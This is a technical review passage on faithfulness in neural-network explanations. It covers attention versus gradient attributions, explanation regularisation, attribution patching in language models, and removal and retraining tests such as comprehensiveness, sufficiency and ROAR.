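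### Visual question answering

Researchers have also tested penalties on systems that answer questions about pictures. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, used models that receive a picture as a set of rectangular regions, together with annotations of the regions that matter for each question. They compared several training objectives:

- *Invariance* penalises importance scores on irrelevant regions, much as Ross and colleagues did.
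- *Alignment* makes the importance scores resemble the human annotations over the whole picture.
- *Sufficiency* requires the right answer when only the relevant regions are visible.
- *Uncertainty* requires the model to spread its probability evenly over the answers when only irrelevant regions are visible.

The results below are for computer-generated pictures with exact annotations. The first column of numbers is accuracy on questions whose mix of types differs from the training set's. The second is how often the model's answer stayed the same when Ying and colleagues added some irrelevant regions back to a picture that showed only the relevant ones.

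| Training | Accuracy, % | Answer unchanged, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 77.9 |
| Invariance, by penalising scores | 38.9 | 76.3 |
| Invariance, by altering pictures | 35.9 | 93.1 |
| Uncertainty | 38.3 | 86.6 |
| Blanking random regions | 39.1 | 92.6 |
| Sufficiency | 40.9 | 90.8 |
| Alignment | 41.6 | 79.5 |
| All four, with penalised scores | 43.8 | 91.7 |

Penalising scores on irrelevant regions raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, slightly less than blanking random regions, which uses no annotations. The penalty did not make the answers more stable when irrelevant regions changed. The stability test favours models trained on blanked regions, which may be why random blanking scored so well. Still, these figures are no evidence that the penalty stopped the model from using irrelevant regions.

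The combined method did learn from the annotations. When Ying and colleagues replaced them with random ones, accuracy fell to 33.3%, below ordinary training. This control matters because Shrestha and colleagues had found that gains from earlier methods persisted with random annotations, so a gain alone may come from a general benefit of the extra training, such as a smoother function, rather than from the annotations.

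Ying and colleagues also compared ways of computing importance scores during training, using a similar amount of compute for each. To their surprise, plain gradients worked better than leave-one-out scores, SHAP and a method related to integrated gradients. This makes gradients practical for training, but scores that are useful for training a network don't necessarily explain its decisions well.

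Ying and colleagues found a link between faithfulness and accuracy in four million predictions. When an explanation did well on tests that remove or keep the highlighted regions and closely matched the human annotation, the model's answer was right about 90% of the time. When it did well on those tests but matched the annotation poorly, the answer was right about 12.5% of the time. For explanations that did badly on the tests, agreement with the annotation had almost no relation to accuracy. These associations are not necessarily causal, as Ying and colleagues note, but they do suggest that training explanations to look human is of little use unless the explanations are also faithful.

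### Identity terms in a toxicity classifier

With text, the aim is often to make a classifier ignore particular words. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019) studied a network that detects toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. After ordinary training, the network gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085, because insults in the training data often contained words for minorities.

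Liu and Avci used word embeddings, but they penalised integrated gradients instead of plain gradients, which they considered inaccurate. They added the term $\lambda\sum_i (a_i - t_i)^2$ to the loss, where $a_i$ is the score of word $i$ and $t_i$ is its target, set to zero for every word on a list of identity terms. A simple staircase function would not escape this penalty, because integrated gradients would include the steps along the path to the input even if the function were flat at the input itself.

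After training, the two example sentences had toxicity probabilities of 0.141 and 0.144. Liu and Avci also tested the network on template sentences, such as "Being … is wonderful" and "You are a moronic …", with different identity terms in the gap. They compared the false positive rate (non-toxic sentences classified as toxic) for each term with the overall rate, and added up the differences. This total fell from 2.77 to 0.01. The same total for false negatives (toxic sentences classified as non-toxic) fell from 3.51 to 0.11.

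These behavioural tests show that the network had almost stopped treating the identity terms differently. A change in the embeddings also supports this. After ordinary training, the nearest neighbours of "gay" were mostly swear words, but after training with the penalty, its nearest neighbour was the padding token, which fills the empty positions in short comments.

A simpler method, replacing every identity term with the same special token, necessarily removed all the differences. But it lowered the F1 score on ordinary comments from 0.728 to 0.607, whereas the penalty raised it to 0.752. Liu and Avci suggest that the penalty preserved some useful information about the terms. They acknowledge that the penalty makes the network miss identity terms used as insults, and that their templates may reflect the biases of the people who wrote them.

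They then reversed the idea and set a target of 1 for toxic words. This improved accuracy considerably when they used only 1% or 5% of the training data, but the advantage shrank with more data as the network learned the words from the examples. When data were scarce, a simple rule that called a comment toxic if it contained any listed word did better than either network.

### Training attributions to match highlighted words

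Explanation regularisation means adding a term about explanations to the loss. In many later studies of text, this term rewards low scores on words that people did not highlight and also high scores on the words they did. Ross and colleagues had avoided rewarding high scores. In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained a language model this way on short film reviews, with gradient×input among the attribution methods, and tested it on the same kind of review and on three other collections. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) ran a similar experiment with 15 training runs per method instead of three.

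The table shows both groups' results for gradient×input, without and with the added term. Both measured the distance from the human highlights by mean absolute error. Joshi and colleagues report accuracy, while Ferreira and colleagues report the F1 score. The two groups' Amazon reviews also come from different collections.

| Test reviews | Joshi and colleagues | Ferreira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
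| Short film reviews, as in training | 94.22 → 94.11 | 94.36 → 94.13 |
| Long film reviews | 89.83 → 95.50 | 91.01 → 91.11 |
| Yelp | 92.07 → 94.55 | 94.41 → 94.72 |
| Amazon | 90.72 → 92.02 | 83.89 → 84.29 |

Joshi and colleagues found no significant benefit on reviews like those in training, but describe the gains on other reviews as significant. However, applying their test to the printed averages and standard deviations for the three gains in the table gives $t$ values of about 1.4 to 1.6, below the roughly 2.8 required for significance. Scores without the added term vary widely between runs, and one bad run in three can make an improvement look large. Ferreira and colleagues also noticed that bad runs exaggerated the average benefit.

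Joshi and colleagues had stronger results on a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A version of the gradient×input method raised the F1 score on an unfamiliar dataset from 46.15 to 54.23, and this gain does pass the test. On the review data, they also replaced the human highlights with general lists of sentiment words, which worked about as well, with 95.83% accuracy on long film reviews. If the gains are real, they do not seem to depend on people's reasons for judging each text.

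Better accuracy does not show that a model relies more on the highlighted words. Ferreira and colleagues tested for this reliance separately by training the model with one attribution method and examining it with others. They measured how well each method ranked the highlighted words above the rest, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. Two of the methods used only for examination, ALTI and DecompX, analyse how information from each word passes through the model's layers.

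| Training | Top-layer attention | Gradient×input | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Reward for attention on highlights | 78.6 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 |
| Reward for gradient×input on highlights | 44.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| Gradient×input forced to match highlights | 63.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 |

Training the model to match its attention to the highlights greatly improved attention's score but hardly changed the scores for gradient×input or DecompX. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model met the target by changing its top layer while its lower layers kept using other words. An attention heat map would have falsely suggested that the model now relied on the highlighted words.

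The reward for gradient×input had little effect even on gradient×input itself. This score depends on the whole network, so changing one layer is not enough to improve it. The usual way of choosing training settings also favours accurate classification over good explanations. Ferreira and colleagues therefore required the explanation term to stay close to the lowest value they could reach. Gradient×input then matched the highlights well, and the other methods' scores rose too. But the F1 score on long film reviews fell to 75.8 and varied widely between runs, and the scores on the other review collections also fell.

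Ferreira and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to the model relying too narrowly on the highlighted words. The training target may also have contributed, because it gives every highlighted word the same value, and Joshi and colleagues suspected that such strict targets harm performance on new data. Heo and colleagues' result suggests a third explanation, that changing gradients at the training examples distorts the model's function on other inputs. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, so it does not show that relying on sensible words makes a model worse. It also used only one pretrained model and one task.

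The forced condition shows an advantage of gradient×input over attention, since the model could not satisfy the target without changes that other methods detected. However, gradient×input's own score rose by 31 points and DecompX's by only 7. DecompX's score did reach 81.3 when Ferreira and colleagues applied the same procedure to attention rollout, which combines attention weights from all the layers. Part of the improvement in gradient×input may have been superficial, or DecompX may have missed a real change in what the model used.

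## Agreement between methods

Ferreira and colleagues tested one attribution method by applying other methods to the trained model. Jain and Wallace make the same kind of comparison in their case against attention, using gradient and erasure scores as the standard. What we can conclude from such a comparison depends on why the methods agree or disagree.

### The correlation experiment

Jain and Wallace trained models on short and long film reviews (SST and IMDB), tweets about drug side effects, newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. They also used the question-answering datasets CNN and bAbI, as well as SNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their main network was a bidirectional LSTM, which mixes information between words before attention weighs them. They compared it with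 an averaging encoder, which transforms each word's embedding separately.

They ranked the tokens of each test text by attention weight, by unsigned gradient×input with the attention weights held fixed, and by leave-one-out score. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. If two rankings of $n$ tokens put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

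The table gives the average τ between attention and each measure. For tasks with classes, it shows the results for one class, such as the negative class for film reviews. A τ of 0.4 means that two rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

| Data | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
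| Drug tweets | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| AG News | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Diabetes summaries | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

In the LSTM, attention agreed only modestly with either input gradients or word erasure. On IMDB, its correlation with gradients was statistically significant in almost every review because long texts contain enough tokens to detect even a weak one.

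The lowest τ values, for 20 Newsgroups, are also the least informative, because attention contributed little on that task. When Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the attention weights with uniform ones, F1 fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both news tasks from their later experiments for this reason. Attention mattered on the diabetes task, where uniform weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706, but its τ with gradients was only 0.47.

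The high values for the averaging encoder are partly built in. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the output layer. With attention held fixed, the gradient×input score of word $t$ on the logit is

$$\alpha_t\,\theta\cdot\left(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial e_t}\,e_t\right)$$

The attention weight $\alpha_t$ is a factor in the score, so the two rankings will tend to agree. In an LSTM, word $t$ affects the hidden states at other positions too, and the score becomes a sum over all of them:

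$$\sum_s \alpha_s\,\theta\cdot\left(\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial e_t}\,e_t\right)$$

Now $\alpha_t$ is only one of many weights that contribute. This fits Jain and Wallace's explanation that attention weighs hidden states, which may contain information from every word, while the heat map displays the weights over single words.

### Two measures against one

A low correlation between attention and gradients does not show which of the two is unreliable, so Jain and Wallace also compared gradients with leave-one-out scores. On average, the τ between those two was more than 0.2 higher than the τ between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than the τ between attention and gradients. SNLI was the only exception. The τ between attention and leave-one-out averaged about 0.3 across the tasks, so the τ between gradients and leave-one-out was roughly 0.5, which means that they still order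 about one in four pairs of words differently.

This is an argument from convergent validity. Two measures with different formulas largely agree and a third does not, so the third is probably wrong. Even Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the paper convincing.

The argument works only if the two measures err independently, because measures that share an error can agree and both be wrong. Gradient×input and leave-one-out are not independent, since gradient×input is a linear estimate of the effect of shrinking a word's embedding to zero. For example, both methods give each of two redundant words a score of zero. Their agreement is good evidence that gradients approximate the effects of single removals in these LSTMs, but much weaker evidence that either method shows which words the model relied on.

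Kendall's τ can also understate agreement on the most important tokens, because it counts every pair of tokens equally. Suppose two methods rank the same three tokens highest, in the same order, but their rankings of the rest are unrelated. Their expected τ is 0.30 for an SST sentence of 19 tokens and 0.03 for an IMDB review of 179 tokens, even though someone who read only the three darkest tokens on each heat map would see no difference between the methods.

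Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words might depress the correlations, and gave two replies. If such noise were the whole explanation, it should have depressed the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out equally, and it did not. This is a fair point, because it shows that the order of minor words is not random in those two measures. They also noted that attention agreed much better with leave-one-out in the averaging encoder, by about 0.375. That reply is weaker. Removing word $t$ from the averaging encoder and rescaling the remaining attention weights changes the logit by

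$$\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,\theta\cdot(h_t - h_\alpha)$$

where $h_\alpha$ is the original weighted average. Attention is again a factor, so even unimportant words will tend to follow the attention ranking. Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that attention and the other measures agree on the top few words only.

### More methods and a transformer

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) tested newer attribution methods against the standard that attention had failed to meet. They compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations to SHAP: Grad-SHAP, which builds on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT scores inputs by how far the network's internal values differ from those for a reference input.

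They applied these methods to the same kind of LSTM as in the 2019 paper and to DistilBERT, a small transformer. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, use attention in every layer to mix information between tokens. They used 500 test texts from each of five datasets, two of film reviews and three of sentence pairs. The table shows the average τ, excluding comparisons between a method and the SHAP approximation built on it.

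| Model | Attribution methods with each other | Attribution methods with attention |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DistilBERT | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.17 |

For the LSTM, the 2019 pattern also appears with better methods. It is clearest for film reviews, where the attribution methods reached an average τ of 0.54 with each other, compared with 0.23 for sentence pairs. For DistilBERT the pattern disappears. The attribution methods agreed with one another less than they agreed with attention (combined across layers by attention rollout), so attention was not the outlier. However, Neely and colleagues did not test gradient×input or leave-one-out, so the experiment does not show whether those two methods also disagree in a transformer.

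Some of the disagreement came from how the methods were run. In the follow-up paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) gave LIME 1,000 altered copies of each text instead of 250. On IMDB reviews with the LSTM, LIME's τ with integrated gradients rose from 0.25 to 0.65. Those reviews had up to 240 tokens, and 250 copies are too few to reliably estimate a score for each of 240 tokens. Across both models and all five collections, τ between the two methods rose in nine of ten cases, though it never exceeded 0.29 on DistilBERT.

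Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its rank correlation with other methods. They argue that if established methods do not correlate with each other, it is unreasonable to require attention to correlate with them. They also show that similar heat maps can have a very low rank correlation (τ). For the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", most of the methods highlighted roughly the same words, including "technically", but their average τ was 0.01. They also doubt that there is one ideal ranking that every method should produce. A ranking may capture only a narrow part of what a model does, in which case several different rankings could be faithful.

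The results from Neely and colleagues support a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. Low agreement between methods is a good reason not to reject one for disagreeing with another, and on DistilBERT it undermines the 2019 argument. But correlation can still be informative elsewhere, because several methods that work quite differently did agree on film reviews with the LSTM. As an alternative, Neely and colleagues propose having people check whether explanations match their intuition, but this would test plausibility instead of faithfulness.

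### When agreement and disagreement mislead

Krishna and colleagues named this situation the "disagreement problem" in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84% said they ran into it in their daily work. They also measured agreement on only the top-ranked features and, according to Neely and colleagues, found widespread disagreement on tables, text and images, whether they fixed the number of top features or let it vary. The order of unimportant words therefore cannot account for all the disagreement. The paper left the causes to later research.

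One cause of disagreement is that the methods measure the effects of different kinds of change to the input. Han and colleagues showed that two methods can therefore disagree even when each is accurate for its own kind of change.

Methods can disagree even when they aim to approximate the same quantity. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both aim to approximate SHAP scores, but in Neely and colleagues' results for DistilBERT, the τ between them was between 0.04 and 0.18, so at least one must usually be a poor approximation. Grad-SHAP and integrated gradients reached a τ of 0.97 on short film reviews with the LSTM. This is unsurprising because they are two versions of one calculation, and it is little evidence of whether either is right.

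Neely and colleagues consider whether methods that agree might be "harmonious in their error". They think this is unlikely if most possible rankings are bad, because unrelated algorithms would rarely produce the same bad ranking. This argument applies to random mistakes but not to mistakes that follow from a shared assumption, such as changing one word at a time.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explanation methods as something developers can control during training, so they can deliberately produce a model on which the methods agree. This may help users who would otherwise see conflicting heat maps. But if training has rewarded agreement, that agreement is no longer independent support for the methods.

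### Leave-one-out as the reference

Researchers still use leave-one-out scores to judge other methods. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses them to assess layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing it among the inputs to each layer so that the total stays the same. One backward pass scores every token, so LRP needs much less computation than leave-one-out.

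Multiplication is a problem for LRP, and transformers multiply internal values constantly. A recent version called AttnLRP splits the score of a product equally between its two factors. You et al. apply this to $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, which gives an output of 24. A network that computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$ gives $x_3$ a score of 12 and the others 6 each, while one that computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$ gives $x_1$ 12 and the others 6 each. The leave-one-out score is 24 for every input in both networks, because setting any input to zero makes the output zero.

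They found the same effect in two small image classifiers that had identical weights and outputs but multiplied in different orders. The AttnLRP scores for the two classifiers had a correlation of only 0.79, while leave-one-out and integrated gradients each gave the same scores for both classifiers. Integrated gradients and leave-one-out still disagreed with each other, with a correlation of −0.37.

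The text experiments used BERT and film reviews. The table shows each method's Pearson correlation with leave-one-out. Pearson correlation takes into account the sizes of the scores, not just their order. The last two columns show how much higher the model's output stayed when You and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked words first instead of the highest-ranked. A larger difference means that the method better separated important words from unimportant ones.

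| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Removal, SST | Removal, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP, an earlier version of LRP, treats attention weights as constants, much as Jain and Wallace did when computing gradients. On SST, it agreed with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP did. When You and colleagues switched individual layers from AttnLRP's rule to CP-LRP's, the largest gains came in the middle and later layers. They conclude that AttnLRP loses accuracy when it passes scores back through the softmax that produces the attention weights.

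Whether this makes CP-LRP more faithful depends on the reference. Leave-one-out did better on the removal test than integrated gradients and attention rollout, but worse than both versions of LRP. On IMDB, its score was less than half that of either LRP version. This is probably because the test removes many words together, while leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one word with all the others in place. You et al. also note that masking a word may give the model an input unlike its training data.

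One argument for leave-one-out is that it depends only on a model's outputs, not on how the model computes them. This helps in predicting the effects of removing words, but it is a drawback for finding out which words a model used. For example, leave-one-out cannot distinguish two programs that give the same outputs but search for "dull" and "tedious" in opposite orders.

The near-zero correlations between integrated gradients and an erasure method also limit how far the 2019 result extends. That result showed moderate agreement between gradient and erasure scores in LSTMs. The two results are not exactly comparable, because You and colleagues used a different gradient method and a different correlation measure from Jain and Wallace.

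### Gradients as predictions of ablations

Research on the internal parts of language models provides a more direct test. Here researchers use gradients openly as estimates of an ablation, the effect of removing or replacing something, and they can run the ablation to see how good the estimate was. In activation patching, they run a model on a prompt but replace the activation (the internal output) of one component with its activation on a contrasting prompt. The component might be a single neuron or an attention head, one of several attention units in a layer. If $a$ is the original activation, $a + \delta$ the replacement and $F$ the measured output, the exact effect and its gradient estimate are

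$$\Delta = F(a+\delta) - F(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla F(a)\cdot\delta$$

The estimate is called attribution patching. Gradient×input is the same calculation applied to a word's embedding, with the zero vector as the replacement and the sign reversed.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note that a 1,024-token prompt in the language model Chinchilla 70B involves 2.7 billion neuron activations, and that measuring their effects exactly takes a separate run for each. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects with two forward passes and one backward pass. It identified the most important components more efficiently than the other existing methods they tested. They recommend using it as a filter, then measuring the highest-ranked components exactly.

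A filter fails when it gives an important component a low score. Kramár and colleagues traced such failures to two causes, one of which is the softmax that produces attention weights. The softmax is almost flat when one weight is close to 1, so the gradient there is tiny even if replacing the component would move the attention elsewhere. They recomputed the softmax exactly and used gradients only for the rest of the network, which removed many of the errors in Pythia-12B.

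The other cause is cancellation. A component may raise the output directly but lower it through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the total is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

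In Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, the error has a general form. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$ at $a$, then

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \text{higher-order terms}$$

The first term measures how much the output curves along the path from the old activation to the new one. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature comes mainly from the rest of the network, whose curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself. The two curvatures were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimate with the component's own curvature produced errors of more than 750%. When they instead computed the network's curvature at five points along the path, the error on Llama-3.1-8B fell by up to 82%.

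This finding suggests that gradients may well estimate the effect of changing an input word less accurately than the effect of changing a later component, though these experiments did not measure that. The whole network lies between a word's embedding and the output, and replacing the embedding with a zero vector or another word's embedding may change it by a large amount.

The number of exact measurements needed to correct a gradient estimate varies greatly with the task. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) aimed to bring the total error below 1% of the total effect in layers of Gemma-2-9B, which have 14,336 neurons each. Replacing the 32 largest estimates with exact values was enough for subject-verb agreement, but working out which of two people a sentence refers to took 2,416 replacements, and completing factual statements took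 5,664. Finding the most important neurons was much easier. Exact checks of the largest estimates recovered nearly all of the true top ten on every task.

The errors were also systematic. In the older model GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and the same components were wrong in the same direction on many prompts, so averaging gradient scores over a large collection of texts does not remove the error. Zhang and colleagues used this regularity to correct the averages. The correction cut the error on factual statements by 75% to 79% in two models, but in one of those models it raised the error on the task about people by 52%.

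*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors in gradient-based attribution. Exact ablation reveals one of them, double counting, but is also subject to the other. Double counting arises because a transformer computes attention by multiplying queries and keys, which both depend on the same input $X$. In the paper's example, $X = 3$, the query is $4X = 12$ and the key is $5X = 15$, so their product is 180. Setting $X$ to zero lowers the product by 180. The gradient at $X = 3$ is 120, so gradient×input gives 360, twice the true effect.

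The shared error, which they call attention self-repair, is the redundancy problem inside an attention layer. Suppose that three positions have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and carry the values 1, 1 and 0, so that the layer's output is 1. If a researcher ablates the score behind the first weight, the softmax moves that weight to the second position, which carries the same value, and the output is still 1. The gradient is zero as well. If $s_j$ is the weight at position $j$, $a_j$ the score behind it and $g_j$ the rate at which the output $z$ changes with $s_j$, then

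$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

In the sum for the first position, the second position contributes nothing because $g_1 = g_2$, and the third contributes nothing because its weight is zero. The gradient exactly predicts the effect of ablating the first score alone, and both methods give that score no importance. Ablating the first two scores together moves the attention to the third position, and the output falls to 0. Edin and colleagues report that self-repair occurs in every language model they tested.

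Edin and colleagues' remedy changes the backward pass. It recomputes the softmax with the weights spread more evenly, so the gradient no longer vanishes and comes closer to the effect of ablating several scores together. It also halves the gradient at multiplications to stop double counting. They report that the resulting scores do better than existing gradient methods in tests that remove or keep the highlighted words. But the modified gradient is no longer the slope of the model's output, so it loses the "known semantics" that Jain and Wallace valued in gradients. Edin and colleagues chose the softmax modification by trial, based on how well it matched joint ablations and how faithful the resulting explanations were.

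## Removal tests: deleting the highlighted words

A developer can test an attribution without relying on a second one by removing the highest-scoring tokens and running the model again. If the model relied on those tokens, its output should change more than it would if other tokens were removed. This tests how well the scores predict the effect of changing the input. It is weaker evidence about which words the model relied on, because it measures the model's response to an altered text that nobody wrote.

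### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two standard measures come from *ERASER* (2020), a collection of text datasets with human-marked evidence by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, a group that included both Jain and Wallace. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to its original answer for text $x$, and let $T_k$ be the $k$ tokens that an attribution method ranks highest. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, write the measures as

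$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(T_k)$$

where $x \setminus T_k$ is the text without the top tokens and $f(T_k)$ is the output when only those tokens remain. High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the model needed the highlighted words. Low sufficiency is good, because it means that the highlighted words are nearly enough by themselves.

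Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for the review "a slow and tedious film with one fine scene", and two methods each highlight two words.

| Highlighted words | Output without them | Output with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow, tedious | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| film, scene | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

The first method scores better on both measures. Researchers usually repeat the calculation for several values of $k$ and average the drops, which gives the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

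A ranking can also score well on one measure and badly on the other. If a classifier needs only one of "dull" and "tedious", a method that ranks "dull" first gets perfect sufficiency at $k = 1$, because "dull" alone preserves the answer. But its comprehensiveness is zero, because "tedious" still preserves the answer when "dull" is removed. If a classifier needs both "not" and "funny", removing either word changes the answer, so comprehensiveness is high, but neither word alone preserves it, so sufficiency is poor. In both cases, no ranking of single words can do well on both measures at $k = 1$.

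Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the order of the scores. Infidelity, which Shilpika and colleagues also report, uses their sizes, so it directly tests the claim that scores predict the effects of changes to the input. It takes random sets of removed tokens, adds up the scores in each set and measures the squared difference between this sum and the actual change in the output. In the "not funny" example, each word has a leave-one-out score of 1, which predicts a fall of 2 when both are removed. The actual fall is 1, so the squared error is 1.

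### Why leave-one-out wins its own test

When the test removes only the top token ($k = 1$), a ranking's comprehensiveness equals that token's leave-one-out score, provided that the test removes tokens in the same way as the leave-one-out method. That method ranks the token with the largest score first, so no other method can score higher on this test. This is true for any model, even one whose reliance on words the leave-one-out scores completely misrepresent.

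The guarantee no longer holds when a test removes several tokens together. Suppose that removing "slow" lowers a classifier's output by 0.2 and removing "long" lowers it by 0.1. Removing either "dull" or "tedious" alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the output by 0.5. Leave-one-out ranks "slow" and "long" highest, although removing them together lowers the output by only 0.3. Tests that remove several words can therefore expose a weakness in leave-one-out, as the test by You and colleagues on long film reviews probably did.

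*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) says that a method that zeroes token representations one at a time is the theoretical upper bound for removal tests based on changes in probability. This is true for the first token removed, but the example above shows that it can fail for later tokens.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, search directly for explanations that optimise comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They use beam search, which builds an ordering of the words step by step and keeps only the most promising partial orderings. The resulting explanations score well, and Zhou and Shah ask why anyone would use a method such as LIME instead if the metric really measures the quality of an explanation.

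If the removal metric defines a good explanation, the best explanation is whatever a search for the highest score finds, and the metric can no longer serve as evidence for it. If the metric is instead an imperfect sign of faithfulness, optimising it may find sets of words whose removal confuses the model, whether or not the model relied on them to reach its original answer. Li and colleagues' 2016 search for the fewest words that change a decision has the same difficulty.

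### The out-of-distribution objection

Bastings and Filippova warn that leave-one-out scores can mislead because the output may change simply because the altered text is unlike the training data. This concern is stronger for tests that remove many words. Suppose a film-review classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.8 for almost any garbled text. When many words are removed from a positive review, the probability of "positive" falls from 0.95 to 0.2, a comprehensiveness of 0.75, whichever words were removed. For a negative review, the probability of "negative" falls only from 0.95 to 0.8, a comprehensiveness of 0.15. The difference between the two scores comes from how the classifier treats garbled text, not from the attribution method.

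Comparing each method with random removal exposes this failure, because random removal would produce the same drops. The comparison is not a complete solution, since some tokens matter more to a text's structure than others. In a chat model, removing the tokens that mark where the user's message ends could have a large effect on any answer. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, reduced this risk by keeping special tokens in place when they tested factual sentences. For questions about a paragraph and for film reviews, they removed words only from the paragraph or review.

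The objection applies more strongly to sufficiency than to comprehensiveness when $k$ is small. Removing the top-ranked 10% of words from a review leaves something close to a review, but keeping only those words leaves a few disconnected words.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, trace the problem to training. A model that never saw texts with words deleted during training hasn't learned a sensible response to them, so its response depends partly on its random initial weights. Two models that respond the same way to ordinary texts may therefore get different explanations and faithfulness scores.

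### Retraining after removal

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", trains a new model on the damaged inputs so that their unfamiliarity can't explain a drop in accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced it for images in 2019. They removed each image's highest-ranked pixels according to an explanation method, trained a new model on the altered images and measured its accuracy. If accuracy fell further than it did after random removal, the method had found important pixels.

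*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapted ROAR to text by replacing words with a mask token, and changed how it handles redundancy. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a model may rely on "great" alone, and a faithful method would then rank "great" first and "liked" low. Once "great" is masked, the retrained model can use "liked" and remain accurate, so the faithful method appears to fail. Li and colleagues' GloVe networks switched between redundant dimensions in the same way.

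In Recursive ROAR, Madsen and colleagues mask a tenth of the tokens, retrain the model, and use new scores from the retrained model to choose the next tenth. Once the model has switched to relying on "liked", a faithful method should rank that word highly, so the next round masks it.

Recursive ROAR was tested on artificial data with 16 features. Four of them carried the same information about the label, and the other 12 carried none. The weights of a linear model served as the attribution. Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as removing the four informative features first, while ordinary ROAR did worse. This confirms that recursion handles redundancy in a linear model, where the weights are already a sound explanation.

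To summarise a whole curve, they compare the area between the method and random masking with the largest area possible. If $p(r)$ is the retrained model's performance after masking a fraction $r$ of the tokens by the method's ranking, and $b(r)$ its performance after random masking, the score is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \left(b(r) - p(r)\right)dr}{\int_0^1 \left(b(r) - b(1)\right)dr}$$

A score of 100% would mean that masking the first few words was as damaging as masking all of them. Zero would mean that it was no more damaging than masking random words, and a negative score would mean that it was less damaging.

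Madsen and colleagues used eight of the tasks and the same kind of LSTM with attention as *Attention is not Explanation*, and they also tested RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer similar to BERT. The table shows the scores for five of the tasks, in percent, averaged over five training runs. The last task, bAbI-3, consists of artificial stories with questions.

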